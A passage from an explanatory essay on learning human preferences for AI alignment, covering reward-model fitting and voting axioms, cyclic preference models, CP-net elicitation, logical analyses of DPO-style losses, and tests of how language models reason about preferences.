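A fit can go wrong even without a cycle. Suppose that 60 percent of annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 40 percent rank B ≻ C ≻ A. The answers win these shares of their comparisons:

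| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other options, but if every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the scores can take any values, the fitted scores always rank answers by their average win rate. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one (any small correction used to keep the scores finite doesn't affect the order). A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores put answers in the same order as their actual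 averages. This ranking is the same as the one given by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

There is a case for B here, since nobody ranks it last and 40 percent rank A last. But B comes first only because C is among the options. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The annotators who prefer A also have a reason to lie. If they all claimed to rank A ≻ C ≻ B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would come first.

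Such a reversal can happen even when people agree. In a similar example from Xing, everyone would rank A ≻ B ≻ C if they thought carefully, but they often overlook what makes A better. Suppose 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C, and 88 percent choose B over C. The majority picks the better option in each pair, but B ranks first because its average win rate is higher than A's.

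Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The grant matters a lot to the other users, but they are a minority, so the reward model learns to give information about it a low score. No method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by their average utility, because different utilities can produce the same comparisons.

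They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or what instructions she received. They studied a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer in 3.7 percent of pairs, while one trained on all the data preferred it in 25.1 percent.

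One remedy is to train the model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, and developers can judge each answer by the low end of its range. The best version reduced the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

### Axioms from the theory of voting

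Fitting scores makes sense if annotators are all trying to measure the same thing and differ only by random error. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that many disagreements about AI systems come from different values, so we should judge a reward model as we would judge a voting rule. They consider two main axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward.
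- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences form a ranking that some reward function can produce, the fitted rewards produce that ranking.

In the example with 60 and 40 percent, the fit breaks the second axiom because it gives B ≻ A ≻ C, while the majority's ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C. The fit can't break the first axiom if the scores can take any values, since an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher average win rate.

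But reward models usually have to compute an answer's score from its features. Ge and colleagues studied rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that the Bradley-Terry fit can then break both axioms. Even if everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may put B above A. A wide class of similar fitting methods can also break both axioms. Methods that use only the majority's preference for each pair can satisfy the second axiom, but all of them can still break the first.

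They therefore designed a different rule, which satisfies both axioms. It considers only the answers that some set of weights can put first without overruling a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one that wins the most majority comparisons. It fills the other places in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gets a similar guarantee by writing the axioms as linear constraints on the reward, after removing enough majority preferences to break any cycles.

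The proofs use constructed examples, so they show that standard fitting can overrule a unanimous preference, but not how often this happens in practice. Anyone who thinks B is a good compromise in the example has a reason to reject the second axiom.

### Models that allow cycles

Zhang and colleagues take another approach, giving each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow on a clock face. One arrow beats another if the shortest turn from the first to the second is anticlockwise. Arrows pointing to 12, 8 and 4 o'clock therefore form a cycle, since each beats the next and the last beats the first. If the arrows have suitable lengths, the model reproduces the Condorcet paradox exactly, with each answer beating the next in two thirds of judgements.

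On four datasets built to contain cycles, this model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models got between 50 and 63 percent right. No set of scores can get more than two thirds of a three-way cycle right. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 7.4 points higher than Bradley-Terry with a small language model and 1.3 points higher with a larger one. But RewardBench mostly tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, so these gains don't show that people's real preferences contain cycles.

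Zhang and colleagues also used their model to train chatbots. After three rounds with the small preference model, the chatbot beat a reference model 48 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for one trained with Bradley-Terry scores, but its answers were about 20 percent longer. On a measure that corrects for length, it scored 38 percent, and the Bradley-Terry chatbot scored 42 percent.

The two-number version, which represents each answer as an arrow, can't represent a cycle among answers that all lose to a fourth. All the arrows that a given arrow beats lie in the same half-circle, and arrows in the same half-circle can't form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) confirmed this failure in an experiment and proposed giving each answer an ordinary score as well as a cyclic part. This hybrid learned artificial data with this pattern faster and more accurately.

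A model of pairwise preferences doesn't by itself determine what a chatbot should write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats that choice as a game between two chatbots, each trying to write the answer people would prefer. At the Nash equilibrium, people prefer a chatbot's answers to any other chatbot's at least half the time. In the Condorcet paradox, the equilibrium chatbot gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

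Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats every other by a majority, so mixing protects minorities only in that case. With the 60 and 40 percent groups, A beats every other answer, so the equilibrium always gives A, the last choice of the 40 percent.

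Modelling pairs of answers can also take more computation. A pairwise model that reads two answers together needs 4,950 comparisons to rank 100 answers fully, while a reward model needs only 100 scores. Zhang and colleagues avoid this extra computation with a model that reads each answer once. Earlier methods for finding the equilibrium also had to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) avoid this in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*.

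### How common are cycles, ties and gaps?

Liu and colleagues proved that if at least three annotators rank the answers at random in a certain way, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But real annotators don't rank at random, and most would put a sensible answer above a nonsensical one.

Xing found a cyclic pattern in Chatbot Arena votes that was too strong to be sampling error. However, the models that Bakshi and colleagues tested, which allow cycles, predicted held-back votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry, and did worse on pairs with no earlier votes. So cycles among language models seem to be real but of little use for prediction. This doesn't settle how often people's preferences among individual answers form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7 to 15.3 percent of sets of three answers, but the judges were language models.

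Ties are much more common. Bakshi and colleagues found that 35 percent of votes between unrelated models were ties, as were 44 percent of votes between versions of the same model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a lower figure, a median of 11.4 percent for pairs of Arena models. Arena voters can also say that both answers are bad, and the studies may differ in whether they count this as a tie.

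Most training datasets don't let annotators record a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) explains how this can make a reward model underestimate the strength of people's preferences. Suppose that 40 percent of people prefer A, 20 percent prefer B, and 40 percent have no preference. If the last group has to choose and does so at random, A gets 60 percent of the choices. A reward model trained on those choices learns odds of 3 to 2 in favour of A, although the odds are 2 to 1 among people who have a preference.

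Gaps are the hardest to detect, because even an "about the same" button doesn't separate people who find two answers equally good from people who can't rank them. A preference that changes when the comparison is repeated may indicate a gap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. Even when they had first called one answer "much better", they preferred it again only 74 percent of the time. The sample is small, and some of the changes may come from inattention.

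Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no preference to report. They studied ratings rather than comparisons. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts differed only in wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17 percent of cases.

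These errors didn't average out, as a defender of standard methods might expect them to. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and removing very inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the suggestion that people were just careless by noting that annotators who pass attention checks are also inconsistent. They admit that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent annotators improves reward models.

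### Should developers copy people's choices or correct them?

If people's choices contain cycles, developers can build a model that reproduces them or one that removes them. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue for removing them. They cite studies in which people chose in cycles although they accepted transitivity as a principle, and attribute the cycles to a failure to keep track of many options. A system that copied these choices would copy the mistakes. They would instead start from axioms that people accept on reflection. For example, once someone says she prefers A to B and B to C, a program can record that she prefers A to C without asking her.

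This method makes cycles impossible, but it can hide errors. If her preference for B over C was a slip, the program derives more preferences from it and skips the question that might have revealed the mistake. The method also assumes that rationality requires transitivity, which some philosophers dispute.

Rodemann and colleagues support their general position with an experiment on two ways of generating text from the same language model. One produced text that was statistically closer to human writing, and the other scored better on a measure of coherence and variety chosen in advance. Human judges found the second more coherent in 66 percent of comparisons. This is evidence against imitating human writing, but not against learning from human preferences, since those preferences decided which method was better.

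The opposing view is that training on observed preferences works. InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, performed better than larger models trained without it, and at lower cost. On this view, occasional inconsistencies may not matter much if the goal is good performance on a specific task.

A more serious objection is that a group can have cyclic preferences when none of its members do. In the Condorcet paradox, each person's preferences are transitive, so giving the three answers equal scores hides their disagreement without correcting anyone's mistake. Rodemann and colleagues recognise that no rule for combining rankings meets every reasonable condition, and suggest using information beyond the rankings, such as signs of how strongly people feel, but someone then has to decide how much that information should count.

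In practice, developers already impose some axioms. Rodemann and colleagues class RLHF as a way of copying observed behaviour, but the Bradley-Terry formula forces the result to be transitive whatever the annotators chose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also corrects comparisons that form cycles, or gives them less weight, before training the final reward model. The formula forces preferences to be complete as well, which is harder to defend as correcting a mistake. Someone who notices that her choices form a cycle may want to revise them, but some preferential gaps remain however long a person thinks.

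## Can logical descriptions of preference be learned, or used to design training?

Bradley-Terry scores predict which answer a person will choose, but unlike the tables of a CP-net, they don't list what the person's preference depends on. A program can try to fill in those tables by asking the person questions. Researchers have also started from a training method such as DPO and derived a logical formula for what it rewards.

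### Learning a CP-net from answers

Filling in the tables would be fairly easy if the program knew which features affect which. Usually it has to find this out too, and most features may not matter to the person at all. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, studied a learner that can ask two kinds of question about yes-or-no features:

- **Membership query:** is outcome A better than outcome B? "No" may mean that B is better or that she doesn't rank them.
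- **Equivalence query:** is this CP-net correct? If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, a pair of outcomes that the net gets wrong.

The membership queries compare only outcomes that differ in one feature, because people find these easiest to compare. A program can act on its current net and treat each correction as a counterexample, so nobody has to inspect the net to answer an equivalence query.

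In their example, a robot chooses Susan's clothes for evening events. An outfit consists of a coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes, with two options for each. She prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white one otherwise. She has no other preferences about the outfit. At first the robot knows only her preference about the jacket.

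1. On the first evening, only the black trousers are clean. The robot picks a black jacket, black trousers and, having no rule about shirts, a white shirt. Susan changes into the red shirt, so the robot adds the rule red ≻ white.
2. On the second evening, only the white trousers are clean. The robot picks a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and Susan changes into the white shirt. Her preference about shirts must depend on something that differed between the two evenings.
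3. The robot asks whether red is better than white with the first evening's coat, hat and jacket and the second evening's trousers and shoes. She says no, so the trousers or the shoes must matter.
4. The robot asks again with the first evening's trousers as well. This time she says yes, so the trousers matter. The robot now has two rules: red with black trousers, and white with white trousers.

The net is still wrong about white jackets, and the robot will discover this only when Susan wears one and corrects it.

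Koriche and Zanuttini proved that, if the counterexamples also differ in one feature, this method learns any acyclic net with at most s + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries. Here n is the number of features, e is the number of arrows, and s is the number of arrows plus the number of table rows. Susan's net has two arrows and six rows, so the robot needs at most nine proposals and six comparisons. If outfits had 1,000 features and only the same three mattered, the limit on proposals would stay at nine and the limit on comparisons would rise to 20.

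They also proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough. Suppose a car buyer wants a sunroof only if the car has four particular extras out of 16. There are 1,820 possible sets of four, and a counterexample to one guess may rule out only that set. With membership queries, the program can start from a car that has every extra and ask, for each one, whether the buyer would still want a sunroof without it, which takes 16 questions.

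### Asking only for comparisons

In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) doubt that equivalence queries make sense for a shop or a recommender system. Customers can't check a whole CP-net, and a shop tries to guess the best product, not the preference between any two products. They therefore designed methods that use only membership queries.

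The simplest method assumes that each preference depends on at most one other feature. For each feature, the program asks the same question twice, changing every other feature in between. If the answers agree, the preference depends on no other feature. If they differ, the program finds the feature responsible by repeatedly halving the list of candidates, as Susan's robot did. This takes at most 2n + e log₂ n questions, where n is the number of features and e is the number of arrows. With 16 features and five arrows, that is at most 52 questions to cover 65,536 possible outcomes. Any method that uses only these comparisons will sometimes need at least 2n questions.

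Without this assumption, the method could wrongly conclude that Susan always prefers a red shirt, because she prefers one both when everything else is black and when everything else is white. If a preference may depend on two features, the program has to ask its question in enough situations to cover every combination of values for any two other features. With 1,000 features, it may need at least 4,000 questions, because it has to check even the features that don't matter. If a preference may depend on all the other features, the program may need every comparison that changes a single feature, which means 5,120 comparisons for ten features.

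If the person may also lack a preference, the number of questions doubles, because the program has to ask in both directions. Even then, two "no" answers don't distinguish a preferential gap from a tie. Koriche and Zanuttini left nets with ties and nets with cycles as open problems.

### Wrong and missing answers

All these results assume that every answer is correct. One wrong answer to the robot's first question would have sent it looking among the coat, hat and jacket.

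Alanazi and colleagues consider a user who answers wrongly or says "I don't know" on certain comparisons every time they are asked. With n features, a table row with k conditions applies to 2^(n−1−k) comparisons. If the user answers none of these correctly, no method can recover the row. In Susan's case, eight such failures would hide what she prefers with a black jacket and white trousers. A single failure is enough to hide a preference that depends on every other feature.

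The program can correct errors by majority vote if they are spread out. It replaces a comparison with the n − 1 others that differ from it in one background feature, and takes the majority answer. With n = 16 features and at most one condition per preference, at least 14 of these 15 comparisons have the same true answer as the original. The vote is always right if at most 12 answers are missing, or if at most five are wrong. But because the program can't detect which answers are wrong, it has to replace every question with 15 others. The net that took 52 questions could now take 780.

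Real inconsistency is often less orderly, since people may change their answer when a comparison is repeated. Most methods for noisy data therefore learn an approximate net. Some preferences also cannot be represented by any acyclic net, such as those of a diner who wants either fish with white wine or meat with red.

Learning a CP-net is harder when the program can't choose its questions. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) proves that learning one from a given set of comparisons is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. With further assumptions about which comparisons the program sees, the paper's algorithm finds a net that predicts new preferences accurately.

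Some recent systems use a language model to answer on a person's behalf. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), students describe the courses they want in their own words, and a language model compares bundles of courses for them. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) do something similar for people bidding on combinations of goods, combining language models with an older method for learning formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D)" from queries.

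These systems reduce the number of questions people have to answer, but a language model that misreads a description may make the same mistake in many related comparisons, and a majority vote would not correct it. The experiments on course assignment used descriptions that a language model had written from known preferences, so they are weak evidence about how well the method handles what real students write.

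### Reading logic out of a training objective

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO's loss, the number that training reduces, and it is hard to see from the equations how they differ. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) translates these losses into logical formulas.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether drinking brake fluid will kill you. The losing answer is a plain no, and the winning answer warns of vomiting and kidney damage. Roughly, a language model accepts an answer as valid if it gives the answer a high enough probability. Let W mean that the model accepts the winner, and L that it accepts the loser. A natural requirement is L → W, meaning the model never accepts the loser without also accepting the winner.

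Richardson and colleagues turn this formula into a loss by using the model's probabilities for the two answers as the probabilities of W and L, which they treat as independent. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.3, though real answers are far less probable because they contain many words. There are four cases: the model accepts both answers (0.18), only the winner (0.42), only the loser (0.12), or neither (0.28). Weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of the cases where a formula is true. L → W is false only when the model accepts just the loser, so its total is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The semantic loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13, and falls as the formula becomes more probable.

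Most losses that developers use don't correspond to a single formula in this way. CPO, a simple variant of DPO without a reference model, depends on the ratio of P(W) to P(L). Both probabilities include the case where the model accepts both answers, and neither includes the case where it accepts neither. Comparing a formula with its negation would instead count every case exactly once, because a formula is either true or false in each case.

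Richardson and colleagues therefore introduce a "preference structure", made up of a core formula, a condition for which cases count, and a condition for which cases count on both sides. For CPO, these are L → W, W ∨ L and W ∧ L. ORPO, another existing loss, has the same core formula but counts only cases where the model accepts exactly one answer. They also derive a new loss, unCPO, which counts every case once.

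| Case | Probability | CPO | ORPO | unCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 0.18 | both sides | not counted | winner |
| Accepts only the winner | 0.42 | winner | winner | winner |
| Accepts only the loser | 0.12 | loser | loser | loser |
| Accepts neither | 0.28 | not counted | not counted | winner |
| Winner's total ÷ loser's total | | 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2 | 0.42 ÷ 0.12 = 3.5 | 0.88 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 7.3 |
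| Loss | | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

If r is the ratio in the table, the loss is −log(r/(1 + r)). Like Rescher's semantics for "better than", this loss compares the values of two propositions, using probability as the measure.

DPO adds two predictions from the reference model, the copy of the language model from before training. Let W₀ and L₀ mean that the reference model accepts the winner and the loser. DPO's ratio is

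P(W)P(L₀) / (P(L)P(W₀))

Multiplying probabilities corresponds to "and", so the winner's side is W ∧ L₀ and the loser's side is L ∧ W₀. The core formula is (L ∧ W₀) → (W ∧ L₀), which is equivalent to two requirements:

- If the reference model accepts the winner and the trained model accepts the loser, the trained model must accept the winner too.
- If the reference model accepts the winner but not the loser, the trained model must not accept the loser.

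If W₀ has probability 0.5 and L₀ has probability 0.4, the ratio is 0.24/0.15, or 1.6. Both requirements are sensible, but the choice of cases is odd. Only seven of the 16 possible cases count, and they don't include the one where both models accept the winner and reject the loser. Richardson and colleagues consider these conditions hard to justify from first principles.

These formulas describe which combinations of the model's predictions a loss rewards, not what people prefer. The annotators' choices determine which answer is the winner, and L → W is the same whether they chose it because it was safer or because it was longer.

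### Counting and ordering the losses

With n predictions there are 2ⁿ cases, and each can count for the winner, the loser, both or neither, which gives 4^(2ⁿ) possible preference structures. CPO's two predictions give 256 structures and DPO's four give about 4.3 billion, though many make no sense as losses. If the "only the winner" case must count just for the winner and the "only the loser" case just for the loser, 16 of the 256 remain, including those for CPO and ORPO.

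Entailment partly orders the losses. Structure A entails structure B if every winner's case for A is also a winner's case for B, and every loser's case for B is also a loser's case for A. A is then stricter, and its loss is never lower than B's, whatever probabilities the model gives. CPO and ORPO both entail unCPO, but neither entails the other. CPO has a higher loss than ORPO in the table, but if we swap the two probabilities, so that the model favours the loser, CPO's loss is 1.10 and ORPO's is 1.50.

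Strictness matters because a model can satisfy a loose formula without learning the preference. For example, L → W is true if the model accepts neither answer. If training reduced the probabilities of both answers to 0.01, unCPO's loss would fall to about 0.01, although the model would no longer favour the winner. CPO's loss would rise to 0.69. In an experiment, unCPO did push both probabilities towards zero.

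Richardson and colleagues compared four new losses with CPO by training a language model with half a billion parameters on about 60,000 preference pairs. A separate reward model scored the answers, and a new loss won if its answer scored at least as high as CPO's. UnCPO won 46.0 percent of the time. The best new loss, which changes CPO by counting "accepts both" only for the winner, won 52.0 percent of the time. Because ties counted as wins, this is not good evidence that it beats CPO. Results also varied by type of task. One loss won 57.9 percent of the time on one group of prompts and 34.7 percent on another, which led the researchers to conjecture that different kinds of preference need different formulas.

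The formulas concern one pair of answers at a time, so they can't be used to check whether preferences among three answers are consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) approaches that problem with statistics instead of logic. For any three answers A, B and C, it adds the log odds that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. It uses the sum's distance from zero to analyse the error that DPO can't avoid, however flexible the language model is. In the Condorcet paradox with three voters, each of these preferences has odds of two to one, so the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1.

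### Readability, guarantees and scale

Susan could read and correct her robot's rule about white trousers. She could also read DPO's formula, but training stores her tastes in the model's weights, so the formula wouldn't show them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) offers a compromise for preference models. A language model compares two options and generates short, general reasons why different people might choose each one, so that people can read and edit what the preference model infers. Ordinary sentences are easier to read than formulas, but they lack the exact meaning that proofs about CP-nets and losses require.

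The proofs also guarantee different things. If Susan's answers are correct and her preferences fit an acyclic net, Koriche and Zanuttini's method learns exactly the right net. Richardson and colleagues proved that their formulas translate back into exactly the losses they came from, but a model trained on one of those losses can still behave badly, as unCPO shows.

DPO scales better than a CP-net because it can use any pair of texts, whereas a CP-net needs a fixed list of features, which answers about brake fluid don't have. The logical analysis is difficult because there are so many possible loss functions. Adding a fifth prediction would raise the number from 4.3 billion to about 18 billion billion. Researchers can't test them all, so they need something like the entailment ordering to decide which to try.

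## Can language models reason about preferences, and do their own choices form an ordering?

A language model that chooses courses or bids on someone's behalf must work out what follows from that person's stated preferences. Whether the model's own choices form a consistent ranking is a separate question. A model could reason perfectly about Ben's evenings and still answer at random when asked about its own preferences.

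### Questions that the preferences settle and questions they leave open

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions about them. Some questions could be answered from the lists. Others looked much the same, but the lists didn't contain enough information to answer them, so the correct response was that there was no way to tell. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b each answered 30 prompts of each question type.

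When the answer followed from one person's ranking, the models made almost no mistakes with up to 100 items. With 200 items, they picked the better of two items in 80 to 100 percent of cases and ranked four correctly in 45 to 80 percent. When two of the four items weren't on the list, the models should have ranked only the other two. Gemini did this at most 20 percent of the time, and the other models never did.

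Questions about bundles of items revealed a more interesting error. Suppose someone ranks pizza ≻ sushi ≻ burgers ≻ jambalaya. Pizza and burgers together are better than sushi and jambalaya, because the person prefers pizza to sushi and burgers to jambalaya. But the ranking doesn't settle whether pizza and jambalaya are better than sushi and burgers without a rule for comparing sets, which the person hasn't given.

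When one bundle was better item by item, the models were right every time in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and list type, and 85 percent of the time in the twelfth. When neither bundle was better, they said so in at most 20 percent of cases. They nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had about 20. Hosseini and colleagues retested two of the models with the list rewritten as a description of someone choosing a meal, and the change made no real difference.

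The models rarely mentioned that they were guessing when they chose by the best item, though the rule is coherent and a user might welcome a guess. Even if we also accept answers that state the rule as an assumption, no model scores above 23 percent.

In another test, the models received 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to decide which of two items was preferred. If a chain of comparisons connects the two, the answer follows by transitivity, and otherwise they are unranked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for chains of length nine and for unconnected items, first when the models answered freely and then when they answered a multiple-choice question that included "not enough information".

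| Model | Chain, free answer | No chain, free answer | Chain, multiple choice | No chain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 97 | 10 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

When allowed to answer freely, Claude always invented a preference between unconnected items, usually by counting how many other items each one beat or lost to. Gemini sometimes did the same, and sometimes decided that the user had made a typing error. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b found every chain of length three, but otherwise stopped searching too early and declared connected items unranked. Their high scores on unconnected items are therefore poor evidence that they can recognise when items are unconnected.

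The "not enough information" option corrected every mistake about unconnected items, but it also made Claude miss most of the chains it had previously found. On bundles, three of the four models did not use the option. A general warning not to assume an answer raised GPT-5.2's score on open bundle questions from 0 to 80 percent but lowered its score on settled ones from 100 to 43 percent. Worked examples helped most models, but only with the kind of question they illustrated. On questions about unlisted items, Claude scored 97 percent after seeing examples of that kind and 0 percent after seeing examples about bundles.

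Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists, but they still got every open question about bundles and rankings wrong because they wrote their assumptions into the program.

Code helped more with finding out whether a solution exists. One task was to pair people from two groups so that no two people who aren't partners would each like the other at least as much as their own partner. This can be impossible when rankings contain ties. With 30 people in each group and no code, GPT-5.2 identified 97 percent of the impossible cases but solved none of the possible ones, because it hardly ever produced a valid pairing. With code, it got nine out of ten right in both kinds of case. But its search methods broke down with larger groups, and with 50 people in each group it again solved none of the possible cases.

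OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released successors to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these percentages apply to the models of 2025. The tested models used the best-item rule even when a program did the calculating, so better calculation wouldn't fix that mistake.

### Leaving the search to a solver

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open ones. In its method, the language model only translates the request into a weighted MaxSAT problem, like the one Engesser and Ciabattoni proposed for norms. A solver then finds the best outcome. Requirements become hard constraints, and each violated preference adds a penalty.

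1. The language model reads a request in ordinary language and lists the variables, hard constraints and preferences. This step is optional.
2. It writes Python code that states the problem to the solver.
3. The solver finds an outcome with the lowest total penalty.
4. If the code crashes or its output has the wrong format, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.

In one example, six jobs have to run one at a time. Jobs 2 and 3 must come before job 1, job 5 must come before jobs 0 and 4, and each job has a preferred deadline. When GPT-5.5 answered directly, it put job 1 in slot 2 and job 2 in slot 5, which breaks a hard constraint. When it wrote code for the solver, the schedule met every hard constraint and missed only job 1's deadline, which no schedule could meet.

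Orvalho and colleagues tested models on 300 problems of three kinds: scheduling, choosing as many points in a network as possible without choosing two that are directly connected, and covering a list of requirements with the best collection of sets. An answer counted as correct only if it met every hard constraint and had the lowest possible penalty, according to a reference version of the problem that the models never saw. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

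| Method | GPT-5.5: network | GPT-5.5: scheduling | GPT-5.5: covering | Gemini: network | Gemini: scheduling | Gemini: covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 0 | 33 | 4 | 1 | 36 |
| Code without a solver | 13 | 9 | 45 | 11 | 14 | 46 |
| Code with a solver | 32 | 41 | 76 | 36 | 44 | 79 |
| Plan, then code with a solver | 51 | 56 | 82 | 56 | 59 | 87 |

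The solver makes a large difference, but many answers are still wrong. An exact solver doesn't make mistakes about the problem it receives, so most of the remaining errors must come from the translation. Preferences seem to be the hardest part to translate. With a plan and a solver, GPT-5.5 solved 92 percent of the scheduling problems without added preferences, but only 20 percent in two of the three versions with preferences. Planning first could also make the open models worse. Qwen3-Coder's scheduling score fell from 22 to 4 percent.

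The six-job example contains an error of this sort. The request also asked for the earliest schedule among equally good ones, but the printed solution leaves the first slot empty, so every job could start one slot earlier without extra penalty. The solver evidently never received that instruction, or received it in the wrong form. Orvalho and colleagues acknowledge that the solver guarantees the best outcome only for the problem the model writes down, and that real users wouldn't have a reference version to check that problem against. Penalties also rank every pair of outcomes, so a user's preferential gap is lost when the model translates the request into penalties, unless the model notices the gap and asks the user about it.

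Other systems use a language model to put numbers on a user's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether such numbers are consistent with each other. They gave six models a description of what someone wanted and asked two kinds of question about flights, flats and hotels: how much the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

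Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B, and both cost $200. If its answers come from a single utility function in dollars, it should also estimate that B would have to be $100 cheaper to match A. Its price adjustments from A to B and from B to C should also add up to its adjustment from A to C. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to remove random variation and still found large inconsistencies, particularly between the two kinds of question. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which is reasonable for a hotel room but less so for a year's rent. A model can fail the test and still rank the flights consistently.

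### The models' own choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is

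P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses A 84 percent of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so 69 percent of the time. Like Bradley-Terry scores, these averages can't reproduce a cycle.

Larger models' choices were closer to what such a formula requires:

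- **Transitivity:** in the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25 percent, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.
- **Fit:** the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately.
- **Lotteries:** the utility of a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, was closer to the expected utility of its prizes.
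- **Free answers:** asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

The evidence for transitivity is good, but the evidence for completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how consistently a model chose the same outcome, and the models had no way to report that they couldn't compare two outcomes. GPT-4o answered "A" whether "A" was $3,000 or a car. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. The researchers interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and treating it as an even split did improve the fit. But a preferential gap could produce the same answers. To tell the two apart, we would have to offer slightly more than $3,000 and see whether GPT-4o then consistently chose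 the money.

### How much the question matters

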